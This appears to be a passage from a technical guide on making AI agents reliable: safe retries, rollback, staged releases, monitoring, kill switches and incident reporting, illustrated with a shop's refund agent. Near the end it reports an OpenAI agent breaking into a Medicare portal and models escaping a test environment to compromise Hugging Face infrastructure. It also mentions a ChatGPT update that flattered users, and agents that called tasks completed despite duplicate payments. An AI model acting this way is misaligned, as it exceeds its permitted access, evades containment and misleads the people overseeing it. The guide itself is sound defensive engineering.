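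Li's results support handing over to a person when the outcome is unclear. When the strongest models had no way to check an action, they usually asked a person, and they produced duplicates in 13% of runs, compared with 28–31% when they could check. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would verify actions before any retry, it asked for help less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

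The agent's closing message won't reveal the problem either. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### When to stop retrying

Even safe retries need limits, because immediate retries add to the load on an overloaded tool. The harness should wait longer after each failure, for example one, two and then four seconds. It should also vary the waits slightly at random, so that a hundred runs that failed together don't all retry together.

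Only one part of the system should retry. If the tool's software library, the harness and the agent each make up to four attempts, a single refund can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls. Retries by the library or harness are also hard to notice. In Li's study, a layer that automatically repeated failed calls cut the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%, because it repeated payments before the agent could check them.

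A time budget limits retries by how long the customer has to wait. Suppose the shop wants to answer within 60 seconds and reserves 15 of them for a handover, which leaves 45 for calls. If each call can take ten seconds, three attempts with waits of one and two seconds between them can take 33 seconds. A fourth attempt, after another four-second wait, could end at 47 seconds, so the harness stops after three.

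A circuit breaker counts a tool's consecutive recent failures across all runs and, after a set number, blocks every run from calling the tool. It periodically lets one test call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. The shop gets about one request a minute, so with four attempts per request, an hour's outage would cause 240 failed calls. A breaker that trips after five failures and tests the tool every five minutes would allow fewer than 20.

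The breaker should count only errors that suggest the tool itself is failing. Otherwise, five customers who mistype their order numbers could shut down the order lookup for everyone. The breaker can't detect a tool that returns wrong data without an error.

### Fallbacks that can fail quietly

When retries run out, the harness can try a simpler way to serve the customer. A fallback can hide the original problem, and it can also fail without an error:

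| Fallback | Example | Possible silent failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tool | Read orders from a backup copy of the database | The copy is an hour old and lacks a recent refund | Issue a refund, cut off the main database and request the same refund again |
| Another model | Switch providers during an outage | The new model reads the policy differently | Run the agent's full test set on the backup model |
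| Fixed procedure | Code refunds any item under $50 that a customer reports as damaged | It pays for items outside the policy | Run it on past requests with known answers |
| Reduced service | Accept the request and promise an answer tomorrow | Nobody works through the queue | Add test requests and see whether anyone answers on time |
| Honest statement | Tell the customer that the refund hasn't gone through | The refund did go through, and staff pay again | Make the refund tool pay and then time out, and read the message |

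When a payment times out, the agent must not fall back to another way of paying. If it gives the customer $40 in store credit because the card refund timed out, she may end up with both. The idempotency key won't prevent this, because the card and store credit systems don't share keys. The agent should tell her that the shop doesn't yet know whether the refund went through and will let her know by noon tomorrow.

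The shop should also count how often it uses each fallback. If the fixed procedure handles half of all refunds for a month, the agent has a problem, even if customers don't complain. Sending a few ordinary requests through each fallback every week would show whether that fallback still works.

### Undoing a chain of actions

Sometimes an agent fails halfway through a task and leaves some of its actions in place. A database can undo a group of its own changes, but it can't undo a payment in another company's system. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a common solution, the saga, which splits a long task into small steps and gives each one a compensating action. Here is a saga for exchanging a cracked kettle:

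| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a replacement kettle | Release it |
| 2 | Charge $10 for express delivery | Refund $10 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4 | Email the customer | None |

If the courier rejects the booking, the harness undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the $10 and then releasing the kettle. It sends the email only after every other step has succeeded, because nobody can unsend an email.

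A compensating action can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action is a separate operation with its own permissions. The $10 refund therefore needs its own idempotency key, a retry limit and a staff member who takes over if it keeps failing. If the courier booking timed out, the harness also has to find out whether there is a booking to cancel.

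SagaLLM, a system for agents, has a language model write the compensating actions in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* warns that the model can make up details, such as the inputs for the undo call. The refund agent has only four tools, so the shop's engineers can write the compensating actions by hand.

Kang and colleagues score actions as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and the same categories apply to effects. Releasing a reserved kettle fully reverses the reservation, charging a card again only partly reverses a refund, and the shop cannot recover returned goods it has destroyed.

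An action's category can change over time. Store credit is reversible until the customer spends it. The shop can delay an action to keep it reversible, for instance by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

There is little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more work on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

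When a task involves several systems, the harness also has to find everything the agent changed. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that every system stores with its changes. Systems that keep old versions can then restore them, and the others can run compensating actions. The undo has to leave other agents' work alone. For example, restoring last night's copy of the order database to fix one wrong record would also erase every order placed since then.

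### Undo after a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply these ideas to agents that repair cloud systems. One agent detects a problem, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth can undo the attempt. Each attempt is a transaction:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, and the harness puts every change on a stack. No other agent may change the system in the meantime.
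3. The agent compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service promises and unhealthy machines.
4. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent reverses the changes in order, starting with the latest.

For example, STRATUS keeps a repair that takes severity from 12 to 18 and then to 9. It reverses one that takes severity from 15 to 30, returning it to 15 so that the agent can try something else. STRATUS either rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, so the agent moves a file to a backup volume rather than deleting it.

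Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems with GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

The best competing agent with the same model solved six. Retrying helped very little unless the agent could first clean up after its failed attempt. Thirteen problems are a small sample, however, and the results are less convincing on a second benchmark, where the system solved nine of 18. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected parts made the artificial faults disappear, which Chen and colleagues say might not work on a real system.

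If every undo works perfectly, the design guarantees that a completed transaction never leaves severity above its starting level. Users could still notice the problem getting worse during an attempt. The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures. A score based on alerts and unhealthy machines wouldn't register a $40 refund for an $80 kettle.

The evidence for STRATUS comes from benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, found reports of four similar systems in live use, but each report came from the company that built the agent.

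### Rewinding the agent and its files

STRATUS restores the system that the agent is repairing. The agent's mistake also remains in its prompt, so a full return to an earlier point has to restore both the system and the prompt. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's prompt and workspace files in a checkpoint before each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the prompt and files, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

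On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways from the same point. Rewinding rescued 15 runs, and carrying on without rewinding rescued four.

They then removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full rewind | 87.8% |
| Prompt not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
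| No note | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Rewinding the prompt but not the files did much worse than not rewinding at all. The agent was presumably working from a description of files that had since changed.

These gains may be larger than the shop could expect. Zhuang and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, and after each failed submission the agent was shown the first requirement it had missed, which is feedback a refund agent doesn't get. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

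### How a restore can pay twice

AgentRewind can't undo actions outside the workspace, such as payments. It copies the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, so a payment made before the checkpoint won't repeat. But the agent may repeat a payment made after the checkpoint, because the restored prompt has no record of it.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated bank to show how restoring an agent to a checkpoint can duplicate a payment. The agent made up a reference number, transferred the money, crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It then made up a different number, so the bank treated the retry as a new transfer. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers placed every crash at the worst moment, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in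 practice. Their survey of 12 agent frameworks found none that reliably prevents duplicate tool calls.

A restore can also bring back a used approval. Suppose staff approve one $320 refund, the agent pays it, and the harness then rewinds to just after the approval. The agent has the approval again and could use it for a different customer. In Zheng and colleagues' test, both attempts to reuse an approval worked when the server checked only that it was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

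To prevent these repeats, the harness needs a record that a restore can't rewind. For the toaster, it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Idempotency key | Case 881, toaster |
| Action | Refund $40 on order 5512 |
| Status | Started at 14:02:10, paid at 14:02:41 |
| Result | Payment number 70413 |
| Approval used | None needed |
| Compensating action | Charge $40 to the card if the customer agrees |
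| Run | Run 9, before the first restore |

The harness should log "started" before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the payment and the "paid" entry, the record will show an unfinished refund, and the harness can look it up in the payment system. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) similarly logs every action as incomplete or complete. *Agent libOS* (2026) argues that a local log alone can't protect outside systems from repeated actions.

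After a restore, the harness compares each new call with this record. If the agent asks for the same refund again, the harness returns the saved result without paying again. If the agent makes a different request, such as a refund to another card, the harness blocks the call until someone approves it. It also rejects approvals that have already been used. Zheng and colleagues propose similar rules, in which a language model judges whether two calls mean the same thing, but they haven't built the system yet. For refunds, code that compares the case number, item, amount and card would be more predictable.

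### What to keep from a failed attempt

A restore can also bring back the mistake that caused the failure. With the $60 lamp, returning to step 4 would leave the wrong plan from step 2 in the prompt, and the agent would probably issue store credit again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer model chooses the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. In the lamp example, that would be the checkpoint just before step 2.

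They also tested whether the agent should remember the failed attempt. On simulated science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, the success rates were:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Restore the earlier state and discard the lesson | 69.4% |
| Keep the lesson but don't restore | 70.5% |
| Restore and keep the lesson | 76.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 271 tasks, so the differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. But the combination probably helps. AgentRewind's success rate also fell sharply when the researchers removed the note.

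What the agent remembers has to match the restored state. Yu and colleagues keep general facts about the environment and a history of earlier attempts, but they leave out claims about the current state that the restore may have made false. For an agent that makes payments, the harness also has to add back any outside effects that the restore didn't reverse:

| Information from the failed attempt | After the restore | Example |
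|---|---|---|
| How a tool or system works | Keep | The courier doesn't deliver to post office boxes |
| A change that the restore reversed | Discard | A replacement kettle is reserved |
| A change that the restore didn't reverse | Keep as a current fact | The customer has received $40 |

A lesson can also be too broad. If the courier's system times out once and the agent writes "the courier is unavailable", it may never try the courier again, even after the system recovers. The agent should record what it tried, when, and what happened, so that on the next attempt it can judge whether the lesson still applies.

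## Release in stages and catch what gets through

Clarifying an error message or rewriting an instruction creates a new version of the shop's agent, which can make new mistakes. The shop should let each new version act for a few customers before it acts for all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to deploy agents in stages and to give them more autonomy only as confidence grows and safeguards mature.

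| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | The agent handles saved requests on test copies of the shop's systems | Known kinds of mistake | Requests nobody thought to include |
| Shadow run | The new version gets copies of live requests, but the harness withholds its refunds and emails | Different decisions on this week's requests, higher costs, delays | How customers respond |
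| Canary release | The new version serves 5% of customers | Wrong payments, complaints, confused replies | Mistakes rarer than about 1 in 250 |
| Wider release | It serves 25% of customers, then all of them | Rarer mistakes, strain on staff and tools | Changes that come later |
| Continued sampling | Staff grade some runs every week | Gradual decline, unannounced model updates | Most individual mistakes |

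The shop should write down the pass mark for each stage before it sees any results. To pass the offline tests, a new version might have to make no more wrong refunds than the current version on the same requests, stay within every spending limit, and pass every test from a past incident.

### What a shadow run can't show

In a shadow run, the current version still serves the customer, and the harness compares the two versions' proposed refunds. If they differ on 4% of requests, staff have 400 cases a week to examine, which takes about 13 hours at two minutes each. A difference doesn't show which version is wrong, and the comparison can't detect the same mistake in both versions.

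Customers don't see the new version's messages during a shadow run, so they can't react to them. Suppose the new version asks which item arrived broken, while the current version guesses. Asking may be better, but the shadow run stops there because no customer answers. The shop also can't learn whether a new email confuses people.

The new version's actions are also missing from the real records. When the harness withholds a refund, it has to return a fake "ok", so the agent won't find that refund if it later checks the real payment record. An agent that carefully checks its payments could then appear to be failing.

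### A canary on 5% of requests

Suppose wrong refunds currently reach 1% of customers, and a new version raises this to 3%. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, known as 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. The number of requests it needs for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.97)}{(0.03 - 0.01)^2} \approx 764$$

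The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives about 770 requests. At 5% of traffic, the new version gets 500 requests a week, so the canary takes 11 days.

| Over 11 days | Canary | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the new version handles | 770 | 15,400 |
| Customers with a wrong refund from it | 23 | about 460 |
| Of those, extra mistakes caused by the change | 15 | about 310 |

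The 11-day figure holds only if somebody finds out which refunds were wrong. At two minutes a run, grading 770 requests for each of the two versions takes 51 hours in total. If the shop waits for complaints instead, it will need longer and will miss many mistakes.

The harness should assign customers to the canary at random and keep each customer on one version, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get two different agents. It should also compare the two versions over the same days, because a holiday sale could raise the error rate of either.

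Other companies' release schedules may not suit a refund desk. In *The Rollback Is the Product* (2026), the blogger paddo reports that the hosting company Vercel releases a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, spending six hours at each stage. The shop's canary would handle only about 18 requests in its first six hours. Even with a 3% error rate, it would have a 58% chance of getting all 18 right.

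### Looking at the results every day

The staff will probably check the results every morning rather than wait 11 days while customers get wrong refunds. If they run the ordinary 5% test each day and stop at the first alarming result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 20%, because each extra test is another chance for random variation to look like a real problem.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One version, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of whether the results fit a 3% error rate better than a 1% rate. Each wrong refund adds ln(0.03/0.01), and each correct one adds ln(0.97/0.99), which is slightly negative:

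$$\text{score} = 1.10 \times \text{wrong refunds} - 0.0204 \times \text{correct refunds}$$

For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the shop rolls back if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77. It accepts the new version if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. Three wrong refunds among the first 28 requests would trigger a rollback.

If the true error rate is 3%, this test ends after about 170 requests on average, which takes between two and three days, and about five customers get a wrong refund. It is faster partly because it treats the current 1% as known and checks only for a rise, so a sale that confused both agents would look like a fault in the new version. It can also accept a bad version quickly, because 77 correct refunds in a row at the start are enough to pass, and a version with a 3% error rate manages that about one time in ten. The shop should therefore keep the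 canary at 5% for at least a full week, even after a good score.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 loosens oversight of a medical AI in stages. Nolla Health's system issues new prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

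ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's own post, gives somewhat different rules. Two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. Review in the last stage covers a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

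Testing on 100 patients is enough to expose a system that is often wrong. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements. But a system with a true rate of exactly 95% would still fail the test 38% of the time.

Rare harm is much harder to detect:

| Patients without a serious adverse event | Rate of such events could still be as high as | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
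|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

The last stage has the same weakness. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one was harmful, a 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including it. Reviewing every side effect that patients report will catch some of the harmful prescriptions that the sample misses. Physicians can also agree with the system because they make the same mistake, for example if the photographs don't show what an examination would.

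The pilot combines review with limits on what the system can treat and prescribe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, doesn't prescribe oral medication and excludes severe acne. Small samples are easier to justify when the worst likely mistake is mild.

Another Utah pilot sets higher pass marks for Legion, a system that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic, a third system, recommended in its first five months. That rate would have met neither standard. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small,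 so the state has begun an independent review.

### A faulty release at Anthropic

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published an account of why users had complained for weeks about Claude Code's quality. As paddo summarizes it, the company had reduced how much the model reasoned to make it faster, introduced a caching bug that discarded its reasoning, and told it to be less wordy, which made its code worse. Explaining how the faults got through, Anthropic wrote that weeks of internal testing had shown "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran". It has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

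A short canary release might not have helped. Paddo points out that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours won't catch a problem that appears only in complaints three weeks later. OpenAI had a similar failure a year earlier with an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The update passed its tests, and OpenAI released it even though some human testers said it felt wrong, then withdrew it within days.

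To roll back quickly, the shop needs the old model, instructions, tools and settings stored together as one version. Restoring only the old instructions won't help if the new version renamed a field they depend on. A rollback doesn't reverse the 23 wrong refunds, so staff still have to find and correct them.

### Signals from live runs

Some problems show up in the harness's log before anyone grades a run:

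| Signal | What it may mean | Example of an alert | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | The agent is stuck | The same call with the same arguments three times | It is waiting for a slow system |
| Corrections | The agent misunderstood | The customer replies "no, the kettle" | She changed her mind |
| Reversals | A decision was wrong | Staff undo twice as many refunds as usual | One supplier recalled a product |
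| Cost | A run is taking too many steps | A refund that usually costs 3 cents costs 15 | The order has many items |

The shop should compare these rates between the canary and the current version. Suppose 40% of customers with a wrong refund complain within a week. The canary's 500 requests would then produce about two complaints at a 1% error rate and about six at 3%. If the error rate were still 1%, six or more complaints would occur less than 2% of the time. Six complaints would therefore be a good reason to pause the canary and investigate, though too few to measure the new error rate.

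Complaints also tend to miss errors in the customer's favor. A customer who gets $40 back for an $80 kettle may write in, but one who gets $80 back for a $40 toaster probably won't.

A fall in a signal can also indicate a problem. If handovers to staff drop from 20% of requests to 5% overnight, the agent may have improved, or it may have stopped recognizing the cases it should hand over.

### Sampling for rare errors

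The kettle run contained no loop, no tool error and no unusual cost, so the shop also has to grade some runs that look normal. Suppose a mistake affects 10 of the week's 10,000 requests, and staff have time to grade 200. A random sample has only an 18% chance of including any of the ten.

Now suppose the signals flag 500 runs, and those contain five of the ten mistakes. Here are three ways to spend the same 200 reviews:

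| Reviews | Chance of finding at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 200 from all runs | 18% |
| 200 from the flagged runs | 92% |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged | 69% |

Reviewing only flagged runs finds the most mistakes, but the shop would never learn about the ones its signals don't detect, so the split is a reasonable compromise. To estimate the overall error rate from it, the shop has to weight the results, as it does with thinned logs. Each mistake found among the flagged runs counts five times, and each one found among the other 9,500 counts 95 times.

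### Who may stop the agent

The shop should let anyone on duty stop the agent without asking a manager. At about one request a minute, an hour's pause sends 60 requests to staff. If the agent was working properly, the pause costs the shop about $300, at $5 a request. If a fault was making half the refunds wrong, letting the agent continue would have cost $2,850 an hour, after subtracting the $5 saved on each correct refund. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 10%.

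Restarting should need more authority than stopping, and should wait until someone has found the cause. The shop also needs a separate switch for each tool, so staff can block refunds while the agent keeps answering questions. These switches should work outside the agent, for example by disabling its payment credential. paddo warns that a team has to build the switch in advance, because adding one during an outage requires the kind of release the team is trying to avoid. Staff should test the switches regularly.

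In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot program, but it could only recommend this. The board also complained that the state had approved the program without consulting it. After the early results came out in May, Fierce Healthcare still described the program as being in its first phase.

### Three months from breach to notice

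An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government didn't find out until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages released to parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, the agent broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.

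| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | 12 August at the latest | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 4 days |
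| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 days |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. When the prime minister announced the breach, he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data elsewhere, and a live alert on such attempts might have let someone stop it before it reached Medicare. The notice took another month to send and went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

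The shop can prepare for a smaller version of this. If its agent shows one customer's order to another, staff should know who tells the customer, who phones the payment company, and how soon. They should confirm that someone has read the message.

### Turn an incident into a permanent test

After an incident, the shop should record when the mistake happened, when someone noticed, when the agent stopped and when the customer received the right refund. The longest gap between these times is often the best place to start. The shop should also find out why each earlier stage missed the mistake. If the offline tests contained no order with two items, the shop should add some rather than only giving the agent a new instruction about kettles.

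To turn the kettle incident into a test, an engineer can follow these steps:

1. Save the order, the policy and the customer's message as they were on the day, with her name and address replaced.
2. Write the right outcome as a final state. The customer has received $80 for the kettle, and nothing for the toaster.
3. Run the old version until the test fails. In the earlier replay, the agent chose the wrong amount 30% of the time, so ten runs have a 97% chance of reproducing the mistake.
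4. Apply the fix and run the test again, many more times. If the fix reduces the error rate only to 8%, ten runs have a 43% chance of missing the remaining errors. Catching at least one with 95% confidence takes 36 runs.
5. Add versions with other items, prices and wordings, because a fix can work for this order and fail on the next.
6. Keep all of them in the offline tests, and update the answers whenever the refund policy changes.

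### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act will require companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. An agent that decides which customers can buy on credit might therefore count as high-risk, though an ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't.

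A 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, and says the amendment also revised the monitoring requirements.

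The 2024 text of *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and within 15 days at most. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after its own staff had documented the breach, though the EU limit doesn't apply in Australia.

It is not entirely clear when this reporting duty starts. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers the first three sections of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the outline of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows that those three sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

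Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to notify the Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI informed the AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. They warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty.
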